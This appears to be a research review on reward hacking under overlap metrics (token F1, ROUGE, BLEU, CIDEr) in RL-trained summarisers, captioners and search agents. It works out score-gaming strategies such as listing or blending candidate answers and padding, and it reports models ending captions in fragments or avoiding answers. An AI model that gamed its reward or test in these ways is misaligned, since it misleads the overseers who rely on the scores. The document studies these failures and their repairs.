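If an output lists k one-word candidates and one of them is the reference, precision is 1/k and recall is 1. F1 is then 2 / (k + 1), so the expected score is

2 / (k + 1) × the chance that the reference is in the list

In the city example, one candidate earns 0.40, two earn 0.47 and three earn 0.45. F1 therefore rewards listing two cities but not three.

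Mortier and colleagues prove that the best list of any given length consists of the most likely candidates. For F1, they also prove that once adding a candidate lowers the expected score, longer lists score lower still. A model can therefore add candidates in order of probability and stop when the expected score first drops. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) relies on the same ordering for a related family of scores.

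The second candidate is worth adding if it is more than half as likely as the first. A model that is more than two-thirds sure of one answer should therefore give only that answer, because no other candidate can be half as likely. If ten candidates are equally likely, giving one scores 0.10 on average and listing all ten scores 0.18. Listing never doubles the score of the best single guess, whereas under containment, listing all ten would multiply it by ten.

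The phrasing of the list also affects the score. "Vienna or Paris" scores only 0.35, less than "Vienna" alone, because "or" counts as a word and can't match anything. The comma in "Vienna, Paris" doesn't lower the score because normalisation deletes it. F1 thus rewards a bare list but penalises the ordinary way of expressing the same doubt in English. If Vienna is correct, "Vienna, but I'm not sure" scores 0.33 instead of 1.

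When possible answers share words, the metric can reward blending them. Suppose the reference is equally likely to be "Mary Shelley" or "Percy Shelley". Either name earns 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.75. "Mary Percy Shelley" identifies neither person, but it always earns 0.80 because it contains both words of either reference and only one extra word.

A more general formula covers both lists and blends. If all possible references have the same number of words, and no word repeats, then

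expected F1 = 2 × (sum, over the output's words, of each word's chance of being in the reference) / (words in output + words in reference)

Adding a word raises this score only if the word's chance of being in the reference is more than half the current score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive the same threshold for software that assigns labels to documents. Once the city list includes Vienna and Paris, its score is 0.47, so the threshold is 0.23. London has a 0.20 chance of being in the reference, so adding it would not raise the score.

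The rule can also favour leaving out an uncertain detail. Suppose the reference is "30 April 1916", and the model is certain to get the month and year right but not the day. "April 1916" earns a token F1 of 0.80, so adding a day raises the expected score only if the day has more than a 40% chance of being right. Exact match would reward guessing the day even at 5%. However, "I don't know" still earns 0 under token F1 because it shares no words with the reference.

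The less a language model knows about an answer, the less likely a word has to be before it is worth including, because the threshold depends on the score the model can achieve, which is lower on harder questions. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information about which documents a label fits maximises expected F1 by attaching the label to every document. They consider this a problem for rare labels. In their case study of 26,853 subject labels for medical articles, maximising the average F1 per label could mean attaching rare labels very often when the classifier knew least about them.

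### ROUGE and BLEU reward different kinds of long text

Adding words to the end of an output never lowers ROUGE recall, because it can create new matches but can't remove old ones. (An extra word in the middle can lower ROUGE-2 by splitting a matching pair.) Without a length limit, a summariser would score highest by writing as much plausible text as possible. Copying the entire source document would often score higher than a good summary.

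When output length is limited, ROUGE-1 recall rewards filling the space with the words most likely to appear in the reference, in any order. These include common words such as "the", repeated as often as the reference is likely to use them. ROUGE-2 rewards likely pairs of adjacent words, so its highest-scoring outputs look more like phrases.

The F1 version of ROUGE-1 discourages this kind of padding, but it follows the same half-score rule as token F1. If the best achievable score is 0.40, any word with more than a 20% chance of being in the reference is worth adding. When it is uncertain which details a reference summary will mention, the highest-scoring output therefore includes some that are probably missing from the reference.

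BLEU is different because it is based on precision, and clipping stops repetition from raising the score. Listing complete alternatives doesn't help either. Suppose two ten-word translations have no words in common, and each has a 50% chance of being the reference. Either one alone scores 0.50 on average, while both written one after the other score 0.46. This agrees with a general result from Mortier and colleagues that a single answer is best if a set of s candidates containing the right one always scores less than 1/s of the maximum.

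BLEU gives a strong incentive to guess at missing details. Suppose a reference has ten words, the fifth is a name, and the model knows all the others. Leaving the name out gives a BLEU of 0.67, a wrong name gives 0.66, and the right name gives 1. Guessing therefore scores better on average than leaving the name out if the guess has even a 4% chance of being right. Under token F1, the chance would have to be above 47%. Under BLEU, leaving out a word breaks up nearly as many matching sequences as a wrong word does, and the brevity penalty reduces the score further.

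When several wordings are possible, BLEU favours the most common one. If the reference uses "big" half the time, "large" 30% of the time and "massive" 20%, and nothing else in the sentence depends on the choice, a model scores highest on average by writing "big" every time. It would score lower if it varied its wording as people do.

*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) examines a method that looks for the translation with the highest expected score, without any further training. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples many translations of a sentence, up to 100 in the paper's experiments, compares each one with all the others, and outputs the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. If the samples resemble the range of possible references, this is the sample with the best expected score.

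The selected translations used common words too often and rare words too seldom. Müller and Sennrich attribute this to the similarity scores, because a rare word appears in few samples and an output that contains it gets few matches. The same scoring also penalises translations unlike any other sample, so the method removed many outputs that copied the source sentence or were unrelated to it. It did this with chrF, the character-based overlap score, but BLEU should penalise such outliers for the same reason.

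The choice of score also affected length. In translation from Azerbaijani to English, the references averaged 15.5 tokens and random samples from the model averaged 15.2. Outputs selected by BLEU averaged 14.4 tokens, while those selected by a version of chrF that emphasises recall averaged 15.9. The BLEU-selected outputs were shorter than the references in all four language pairs the paper reports. The brevity penalty evidently pulls outputs towards the reference length, but they do not always reach it.

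*Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) describes a similar problem in older translation systems. They were tuned on a smoothed BLEU that adds one to both the number of matching n-grams and the total. This treats the reference as if it had an extra n-gram, but the brevity penalty still uses the original length, so short outputs are penalized too little. Scoring each sentence separately also contributes, because a sentence that is too long loses precision and gains nothing. In a score for a whole test set, it can make up for another sentence that is too short. Tuning on BLEU for the whole set produced translations of the right length. GRPO scores outputs one at a time, so it could have the same bias towards short outputs.

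### Why training may not reach these optima

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. Song and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of about 8,100 questions in their main training stage, or roughly 130,000 in total. In a run of that size, a model that lists two candidates once in every thousand outputs would produce about 130 such lists, but it would almost certainly never list all 365 possible birthdays.

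Some of the highest-scoring outputs are also hard to reach through small changes. Under token F1, "Vienna, Paris" scores higher than "Vienna", but "Vienna or Paris" scores lower than either. A model that expresses doubt with "or" would learn to stop using it, and might never produce the version with a comma.

The KL penalty, which Sun and colleagues include in their training objective, limits training as well. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

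starting probability × exp(expected reward / β)

If β is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, and the starting model writes "Vienna" 1,000 times as often as "Vienna, Paris", the two metrics lead to different outputs. Under containment, the list's expected reward is 0.30 higher, which multiplies its probability relative to "Vienna" by about 1,800 and makes it the more common output. Under token F1, the advantage is only 0.067 and the factor is about 5, so the model still writes "Vienna" nearly 200 times as often. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would change these factors. The penalty is also often much weaker. Song and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for one model and 0 for another, which would barely restrain listing under either metric.

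Sparse rewards are another obstacle. As Nakov and colleagues point out, unsmoothed BLEU gives zero to an output that matches three-word phrases but no longer ones, just as it does to an output that matches nothing. The training signal against "I don't know" is also sparse, because GRPO makes an abstention less likely only if another output in the same group earns a reward. If guesses are right 1% of the time, a group of 16 guesses contains a correct one only about 15% of the time. Abstentions should therefore disappear slowly on the hardest questions, unless the model learns to guess on easier questions and starts guessing on the hardest ones too.

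The assumption of accurate probabilities is also doubtful. In the 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues, the prompt stated the scoring rule, which in one condition was equivalent to losing three points for each error. On that scale, all four models averaged below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model this overconfident might list fewer alternatives than its actual accuracy justifies.

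In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the reward for short answers was 1 if the model answered correctly or said it was uncertain, and 0 if it answered incorrectly. A model could get the maximum reward by expressing uncertainty every time, but after training, Qwen3-8B expressed uncertainty on only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong, and its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

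## What did earlier translation, summarisation and captioning systems learn from these rewards?

Between about 2015 and 2022, researchers trained many translation, summarisation and captioning systems on BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores. The scores usually rose, but human judges often found no improvement in the outputs, and some systems learned to write broken sentences.

### Why researchers trained on the test metric

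The standard way to train a text generator is to show it the beginning of a reference text and raise the probability it gives to the reference's next word. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) pointed out two problems with this. The first, which it called exposure bias, is that the model always continues the reference during training but continues its own text in use. Because it was not trained to recover from its own mistakes, one error can lead to more. The second is that researchers judged the finished text by BLEU or ROUGE, which next-word training does not directly optimise.

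Reinforcement learning offered a way to solve both problems, because the model practises on its own outputs and any score can be the reward. But training was hard to start, because a model choosing at random from about 10,000 words almost never produces a sentence that receives any reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with next-word training. They then applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence, and extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole sentence.

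The MIXER training method raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU on German-English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.2. But the gains did not always carry over to other metrics. The headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 from next-word training alone, while a model trained on BLEU scored 9.3.

Ranzato and colleagues concluded that developers should train on whichever metric they will use for testing. But their results also suggest that the model partly learned habits that suit one scoring formula, such as a certain length or choice of words. BLEU fell when the model was trained on ROUGE-2, whereas it should have risen if the training had simply produced better headlines.

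### Google's translation system

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tried the idea on a much larger scale in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, using 36 million English-French sentence pairs. They trained the model on next-word prediction until it stopped improving, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors, and then spent about three more days on reinforcement learning.

The reward was a variant of BLEU for single sentences. It pools all sequences of one to four words, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower. Like GRPO today, the method compared each translation's reward with the average for several samples, in this case 15.

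Average BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. For English to German, it rose by about 0.4 on the development set but fell slightly on the test set. The researchers then combined eight English-French models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English to French | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
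| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 points of BLEU and 0.59 to the rating. At that rate, the further 0.81 points of BLEU from reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but it fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues caution that 500 sentences is a small sample and that people may not notice such a small change in BLEU, so the result is weak evidence that the training did no good. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

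The training taught the model something useful, although simpler methods could achieve much of it. Wu and colleagues had added two rules to the software that searches for the best translation, one to stop it favouring short outputs and one to penalise leaving source words untranslated. Without reinforcement learning, these rules raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 31.4. With reinforcement learning, BLEU was 32.0 without the rules, and adding them raised it by only 0.2. The researchers attribute this smaller gain to the model having learned to translate the whole sentence, because leaving parts out lowered its reward.

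### Broken sentences in summaries and captions

Captioning researchers had more success at first. Their main metric was CIDEr, which compares the word sequences in a caption with those in several reference captions and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced a simple baseline for the reward, the score of the caption that the model writes when it always picks the most likely next word. CIDEr, which can exceed 100, rose from 90.9 to 106.3, and BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR also went up.

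Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used the same method to train a summariser on about 287,000 news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. They compared a model trained on next-word prediction with two that were trained further, one on ROUGE-L alone and one on a mixture of ROUGE-L and next-word prediction. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and how well it covered the important points.

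| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often broke down towards the end. One about a Formula 1 race begins with complete sentences but ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps", and its last two words, "In" and "And", stand alone as sentences. This summary has a ROUGE-1 of 50, compared with 42 for the readable summary from the model trained to predict the next word. Common words such as "in" and "and" can raise the score even when they don't form a sentence.

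ROUGE-2 caused a different problem when Paulus and colleagues tried it as the reward. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence. The half-score rule from the previous section may explain this, assuming the reward was the F1 version they report. Their ROUGE-2 scores were about 0.16, so an extra word pair was worth adding if it had more than about an 8% chance of matching the reference.

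The rise in all four metrics had hidden similar faults in image captions. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained captioning models on CIDEr with the self-critical method and found that 46% of one model's captions ended in a fragment such as "with a" or "on a". One such caption, "A tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr score of 160. On the official test server, 73% of another model's captions ended this way.

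Ending a caption in "with a" probably raises its score because the phrase can follow almost any object, so adding it often completes a word sequence found in one of the reference captions. The noun that should come next is much harder to guess. Counting the end of the caption as a word would reduce this incentive, since the references do not end in "with a".

Guo and colleagues also cut off the fragments to measure how much they contributed to the score. The table shows the results for a model with attention, which lets it focus on different parts of the image as it writes.

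| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | Captions with a broken ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 95.1 | 24.8 | 0% |
| CIDEr | 105.7 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| CIDEr, with broken endings cut off | 100.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| CIDEr, limited to common four-word sequences | 102.0 | 25.6 | 0% |
| CIDEr, limited by a small language model | 105.9 | 25.4 | 0% |

Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by 10.6 points, but 4.9 of those points came from the fragments, so nearly half of the apparent improvement was reward hacking. The rest may reflect better descriptions, but the METEOR score, which was not used as the reward, fell below its original level once the fragments were gone.

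### How researchers repaired the outputs

The most common repair was to keep some next-word training in the mixture. Paulus and colleagues minimised

γ × ROUGE loss + (1 − γ) × next-word loss

with γ set to 0.9984. The next-word loss had a tiny weight, but it adds up over every word of the reference and is naturally much larger than a difference between two ROUGE scores. Because the references are fluent, this part of the training keeps strengthening ordinary grammar while the reward pushes towards overlap. Wu and colleagues used a similar mixture at Google. It differs from a KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point without showing it any more human writing.

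The mixture gave Paulus and colleagues their most readable and most relevant summaries, although it lowered ROUGE-L by about two points. The summaries were still unreliable. In the Formula 1 example, the mixed model wrote that Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is garbled and false. Neither ROUGE nor the next-word loss measures whether a summary agrees with the article. The mixed model's ROUGE-1 score of 39.87 was also only slightly higher than the 39.2 achieved by copying an article's first three sentences.

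Guo and colleagues instead restricted what the captioning model could write. They listed every four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the training captions, and let the model choose only words that completed one of them. This cut the average number of options for the next word from more than 9,000 to 56 and eliminated the broken endings. In 1,000 comparisons covering 200 images, people preferred the restricted model's caption 400 times and the unrestricted model's 251 times, and saw no difference in the rest.

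Guo and colleagues then replaced the list with a small language model that ruled out unlikely words. CIDEr recovered to 105.9, slightly higher than with the fragments, so the fragments were an easy way to reach a high score but not the only one. On the official test server, however, the version with fragments scored higher, 109.3 to 104.3.

Summarisers with high ROUGE scores tended to copy long passages from the article, so *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) changed the reward to combine overlap with a second objective that encouraged new wording. This can discourage copying, but researchers have to notice each unwanted behaviour and write a correction for it.

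### Did the reward teach the models anything?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether translation systems were learning from the reward at all. They trained a German-English system with a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training but gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

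Training can change a model even when every output gets the same reward. Suppose the model gives its most likely next word a 70% chance. Each time it draws that word, the update raises the word's internal score by 0.3 units, and each time it draws another word, the update lowers the first word's score by 0.7. These changes cancel out on average, but in a short run the same context comes up only a few times, and the most likely word usually gains. Choshen and colleagues called this growing confidence in already likely words the peakiness effect. They suspected that this effect, rather than the reward, accounted for much of the reported progress, since earlier work had linked more confident models to higher scores.

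They also simulated how quickly reinforcement learning could correct a wrong preference. Their simulated model chose one word from a vocabulary of about 30,000 and received the highest reward for the correct one. The correct word became the most likely within 100,000 updates if it started in second place, but not if it started third or fourth. When the real translation system's top choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Reinforcement learning would therefore mostly help where the model was already nearly right.

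Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments that used reinforcement learning to train two models on German-English subtitles of TED talks. One model had already trained on these subtitles, while the other had trained on a different collection of texts and had more to learn.

| Reward | BLEU, familiar texts | BLEU, new texts |
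|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, comparing five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

No reward made much difference on familiar texts, which may explain why Choshen and colleagues saw so little benefit from a real reward. On new texts, BLEU rewards raised scores by as much as 6.7 points, while a constant reward didn't raise them at all. The constant reward also made the model more confident than any real reward did, so confidence alone cannot explain the gains.

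The table also shows that negative feedback matters. BLEU is never below zero, so without a baseline, training makes every sampled translation more likely and only raises the good ones more. Subtracting the average score as a baseline makes translations that score below it less likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that this also helped correct words move up from low ranks, as did sampling more varied translations. But in Choshen and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a baseline had stopped the model from learning at all, which they took as a further sign that the reward was not responsible for the improvement.

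Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results are convincing evidence that a model can learn from a BLEU reward when it has room to improve. They do not show that the translations improved as much as the scores did, because BLEU was both the reward and the test. The problem that Choshen and colleagues demonstrated should not arise under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward produces no update. But their point about starting ability still applies, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that these methods would fail on an untrained model.

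### From overlap to human preferences

If people disliked what ROUGE rewarded, researchers could train on people's judgments instead. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE ranked whole systems well but could hardly identify which individual summaries people liked. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings. This model compared each summary with its source document, so it needed no reference summary. Summarisers trained on its scores received higher human ratings than the best earlier systems.

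Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with much larger models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected about 65,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained a summariser to raise the reward model's score, with a KL penalty. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references. Some of the advantage came from length, because training on preferences made the summaries longer.

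"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compared ROUGE with its reward model by generating several summaries of each post, keeping the one with the highest score, and asking people to judge it. Choosing from more summaries optimises the score more strongly, and as the number grew, quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE than with the reward model, and at a much lower level. This method does not train the summariser, so ROUGE was a poor guide to quality even among summaries the model would have written anyway. Its poor result is therefore unlikely to come from the kind of broken sentences that Paulus and colleagues saw.

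ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's choices about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. The reward model still matched people's choices 62% of the time. It also detected errors that simple overlap scores miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves most of the words unchanged, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

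The reference summaries were part of the problem. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on the news dataset Paulus and colleagues had used, people preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. A model with a perfect ROUGE score would have reproduced the summaries that people liked less.

Reward models also have weaknesses. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty and optimised too hard against an early version, its predictions kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. They note that the same happens with ROUGE. Their later reward model was also biased towards length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76% of the time. Collecting the comparisons also took thousands of hours of human work, while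 ROUGE takes almost no further work once the references exist.

By 2022, researchers treated overlap metrics as one kind of reward among many. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced RL4LMs, a software library for training models on BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, learned metrics or models of human preference. Its developers tested each model on several metrics, including some for fluency, to make reward hacking easier to detect. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a film review sounded. Without a KL penalty, the model easily got high rewards, but its text became less natural.

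The developers also proposed a training method that excludes unlikely next words, much as Guo and colleagues had done for captions. They concluded from automatic metrics and human evaluation that reinforcement learning generally matched human preferences better than imitation did. This conclusion covers several kinds of reward, so it is not evidence that BLEU or ROUGE was a good one.

Training on human preferences became the standard way to turn language models into chatbots. String matching later returned as a reward for tasks with short, checkable answers, such as those given to the search agents described earlier, and Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU in 2025. Paulus and colleagues had trained a small network that learned to write only from news summaries, and a few thousandths of a point of ROUGE could be enough to pull it away from normal grammar. A modern language model has seen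 far more text and starts with a much stronger tendency to write complete sentences, so the same kind of reward is more likely to teach it habits that read well and are therefore harder to notice.

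## Do models learn to list answers, pad them or withhold them?

Search agents look up information and then give a short answer, so exact match, containment and token F1 can all serve as their reward. Researchers who trained otherwise identical agents on different metrics report that some wrote very long answers, searched carelessly or stopped answering. Clear cases of agents listing several candidate answers are harder to find.

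### One training episode

Sun and colleagues print an episode that begins with the question "What is the place of birth of Clara Novello's father?" The reference answer is "London, England". The prompt tells the agent to reason inside one pair of tags, put search queries inside another, and give its final answer inside a third without detailed explanation.

The model writes until it completes a search query. The software then pauses it, runs the search, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. In this episode, the first search did not give the birthplace, but one result mentioned Vincent Novello's eldest daughter, and the model inferred that he was the father. It then searched for his birthplace and answered "London, England".

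The software then scores the text between the answer tags and uses that score as the reward for the whole episode. The update leaves out the search results, which the model did not write. When Sun and colleagues included them, the exact-match score of a Llama agent with 3 billion parameters fell from 36.1% to 34.5%.

An episode can also end without an answer if the agent runs out of searches or tokens, writes faulty tags or refuses. The table shows how the metrics would score several endings to the Novello episode. The first is the agent's real answer and the others are invented.

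| Final answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, England | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vincent Novello was born in London, England | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| London, England or Genoa, Italy | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| London | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Oxford, England | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Genoa, Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, whereas F1 often gives it partial credit.

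### Reports of very long answers

Song and colleagues tried exact match, containment and F1 when they trained their agent, R1-Searcher. Containment led to the long answers with extraneous text mentioned earlier. The agent may have been listing candidates, or it may have copied search results into its answer. A copied passage is marked correct whenever it contains the reference answer, even if the agent can't identify which part answers the question.

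F1 gave better results than exact match in the same experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) describe this as a small side comparison, with one run per reward on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Sun and colleagues switched their reward from what they called exact match to F1 because they believed their agent was writing very long answers to raise the chance of including the correct one. Strict exact match would not reward such answers, so the original reward probably checked only whether the response contained the correct answer. The paper does not give the reward's matching rule, although it uses strict exact match for testing.

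F1 would discourage such answers whatever the earlier rule was, but the paper gives no lengths, scores or sample answers from the runs that went wrong. Sun and colleagues also used F1 to train every reinforcement-learning agent in their main comparison, so their results do not show how much the other reward harmed accuracy.

### Agents that stopped answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026). They started from Search-R1, an established method that trains search agents with exact match, and changed the reward while keeping the data and search engine the same. They used PPO to train 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on questions from two datasets, then tested them on seven datasets. The prompt told the agents to search and answer without first writing out their reasoning.

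Over the first 250 training steps, answers had a mean length of 2.85 with the F1 reward and 2.42 with exact match. Nine in ten answers were no longer than 4 with F1 and 3 with exact match. The paper does not specify whether these lengths are in words or tokens, but the difference is small either way. Strict exact match produced the shorter answers, which is another reason to doubt that it caused the very long ones in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

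Later in training, the F1 agents' scores dropped sharply at both model sizes. The agents gave far fewer answers, but those answers were about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They then added small penalties for skipping a search or an answer. The table shows average test scores for all three rewards.

| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, token F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token F1 |
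|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Without penalties, the larger agent trained on F1 scored lower than the one trained on exact match, even on F1. The smaller agents had nearly equal F1 scores.

Xu and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to stop answering because a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, and not answering is simpler. This explanation is incomplete, because guessing still has a higher expected reward than not answering. It also applies more strongly to exact match, which gives every wrong answer zero, yet the exact-match agents trained stably with the same prompt and training method.

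Answer avoidance appears to be a breakdown in training. It isn't reward hacking as defined earlier, because the reward went down. One possible cause is that an update against a poor answer lowers the probability of every token in the episode, including the tags that open the answer. If this happens often enough, the agent may become less likely to answer. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the same thing could happen with either metric.

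Their other experiments show that exact match does not prevent the problem. The larger agent also broke down under it when the prompt required reasoning inside tags after every search. The agent first wrote empty or repetitive reasoning, and later it sometimes refused to answer or never reached an answer. In one late episode, it was asked when the first *Curious George* book came out, and the search results gave 1941. It wrote "1941" repeatedly inside its reasoning tags, but the printed excerpt never shows the year inside the answer tags. That year would have scored zero anyway, because the reference answer was 1939.

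Shortly before this breakdown, the number of reasoning tags in an episode correlated with its reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Exact match does not score those tags, but the update reinforces everything in a successful episode. Tags that happened to accompany correct answers could therefore have become more common even if they did not help produce those answers.

The training method mattered too. With exact match as the reward and the prompt that left out reasoning, GRPO runs often collapsed, while runs with PPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, remained stable.

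### Penalties for skipping steps

Xu and colleagues' repair changed the reward to

reward = F1 − 0.1 × (1 if the agent never searched) − 0.1 × (1 if it gave no answer)

An agent that searches and answers incorrectly can still get 0, but one that searches and gives no answer gets −0.1. The penalties ended the answer avoidance and raised the larger agent's average exact match from 0.391 to 0.429.

Most of this gain made up for the damage from the collapse, since training on exact match alone had reached 0.422. The advantage over exact match was also small in three of four comparisons:

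| Model and training method | Exact match reward | F1 reward with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| 7B, REINFORCE | 0.425 | 0.442 |
| 3B, PPO | 0.297 | 0.321 |
| 3B, REINFORCE | 0.328 | 0.331 |

These figures give all seven test sets equal weight. (For the larger agent trained with REINFORCE on exact match, Xu and colleagues report 0.437, the mean of separate averages for simple and multi-step questions.) F1 with penalties did better each time, but the paper gives only one result per setting. The researchers also did not try the penalties with exact match, so the advantage may come more from the penalties than from F1.

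The penalties discourage agents from giving no answer, but they don't encourage honesty. An agent can avoid the penalty for leaving out the answer tags by writing "I don't know" between them, but F1 already favours guessing over abstaining, and the penalty could strengthen that incentive. Favouring guesses is reasonable for a benchmark where every question has an answer, but it could do harm in a product.

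The penalty for never searching addresses a different weakness. A reward based only on the final answer gives an agent no credit for searching well when it answers incorrectly, and full credit for a lucky guess without a search. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained agents on exact match and looked for episodes in which the agent did not search, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. With a 3-billion-parameter model, 23.4% of episodes had at least one of these faults. The final answer matched the reference in 19.8% of the faulty episodes and 52.0% of the others. The faults may not have caused the whole gap, because hard questions could lead to both repeated searches and wrong answers.

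Wang and colleagues therefore divided training into two stages. In the first, the reward was 1 if the reference appeared anywhere in the search results and 0 otherwise. This is a containment match on what the agent found instead of what it wrote. Exact match rose until about step 50 and then fell abruptly, although the agent kept getting better at finding text that contained the reference. The reward ignored the final answer, so the agent could get worse at answering without losing any reward.

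The second stage, which used exact match, raised the share of matching answers from 29.2% to 40.3% and reduced faulty searching. Starting this stage after exact match had collapsed made training slower and less stable. The finished agent averaged 0.363 across the seven test sets, compared with 0.336 for training on exact match alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.418 and 0.396.

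When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 in the first stage for episodes with faulty searches, the final average fell from 0.363 to 0.347. Penalizing a repeated query, even a wasteful one, can discourage an agent from searching further. Xu and colleagues penalized only episodes with no search at all or no answer.

### Partial credit in a very small agent

Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which they trained with GRPO on questions that require combining two to four facts. The rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to answers in the correct format that would otherwise earn zero. They trained the model three times with each reward, using different random seeds and keeping the other settings the same.

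The next table shows average scores on 51,713 test questions from seven datasets. For each run, the researchers used the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best exact match score from the first 180 steps.

| Training reward | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.146 |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Token F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 |
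| Token F1 with a floor | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 |

Training on exact match gave the worst result on all three metrics, including exact match itself, where it came last for every seed. If the choice of reward made no difference, it would come last for every seed in about one of 27 experiments. The evidence is moderate, and part of the gap may come from slow learning. In the longest run, the exact-match agent improved from 0.249 at step 180 to 0.318 by step 310, slightly better than the agent with the floor (0.309) but still behind the one trained on plain F1 (0.352).

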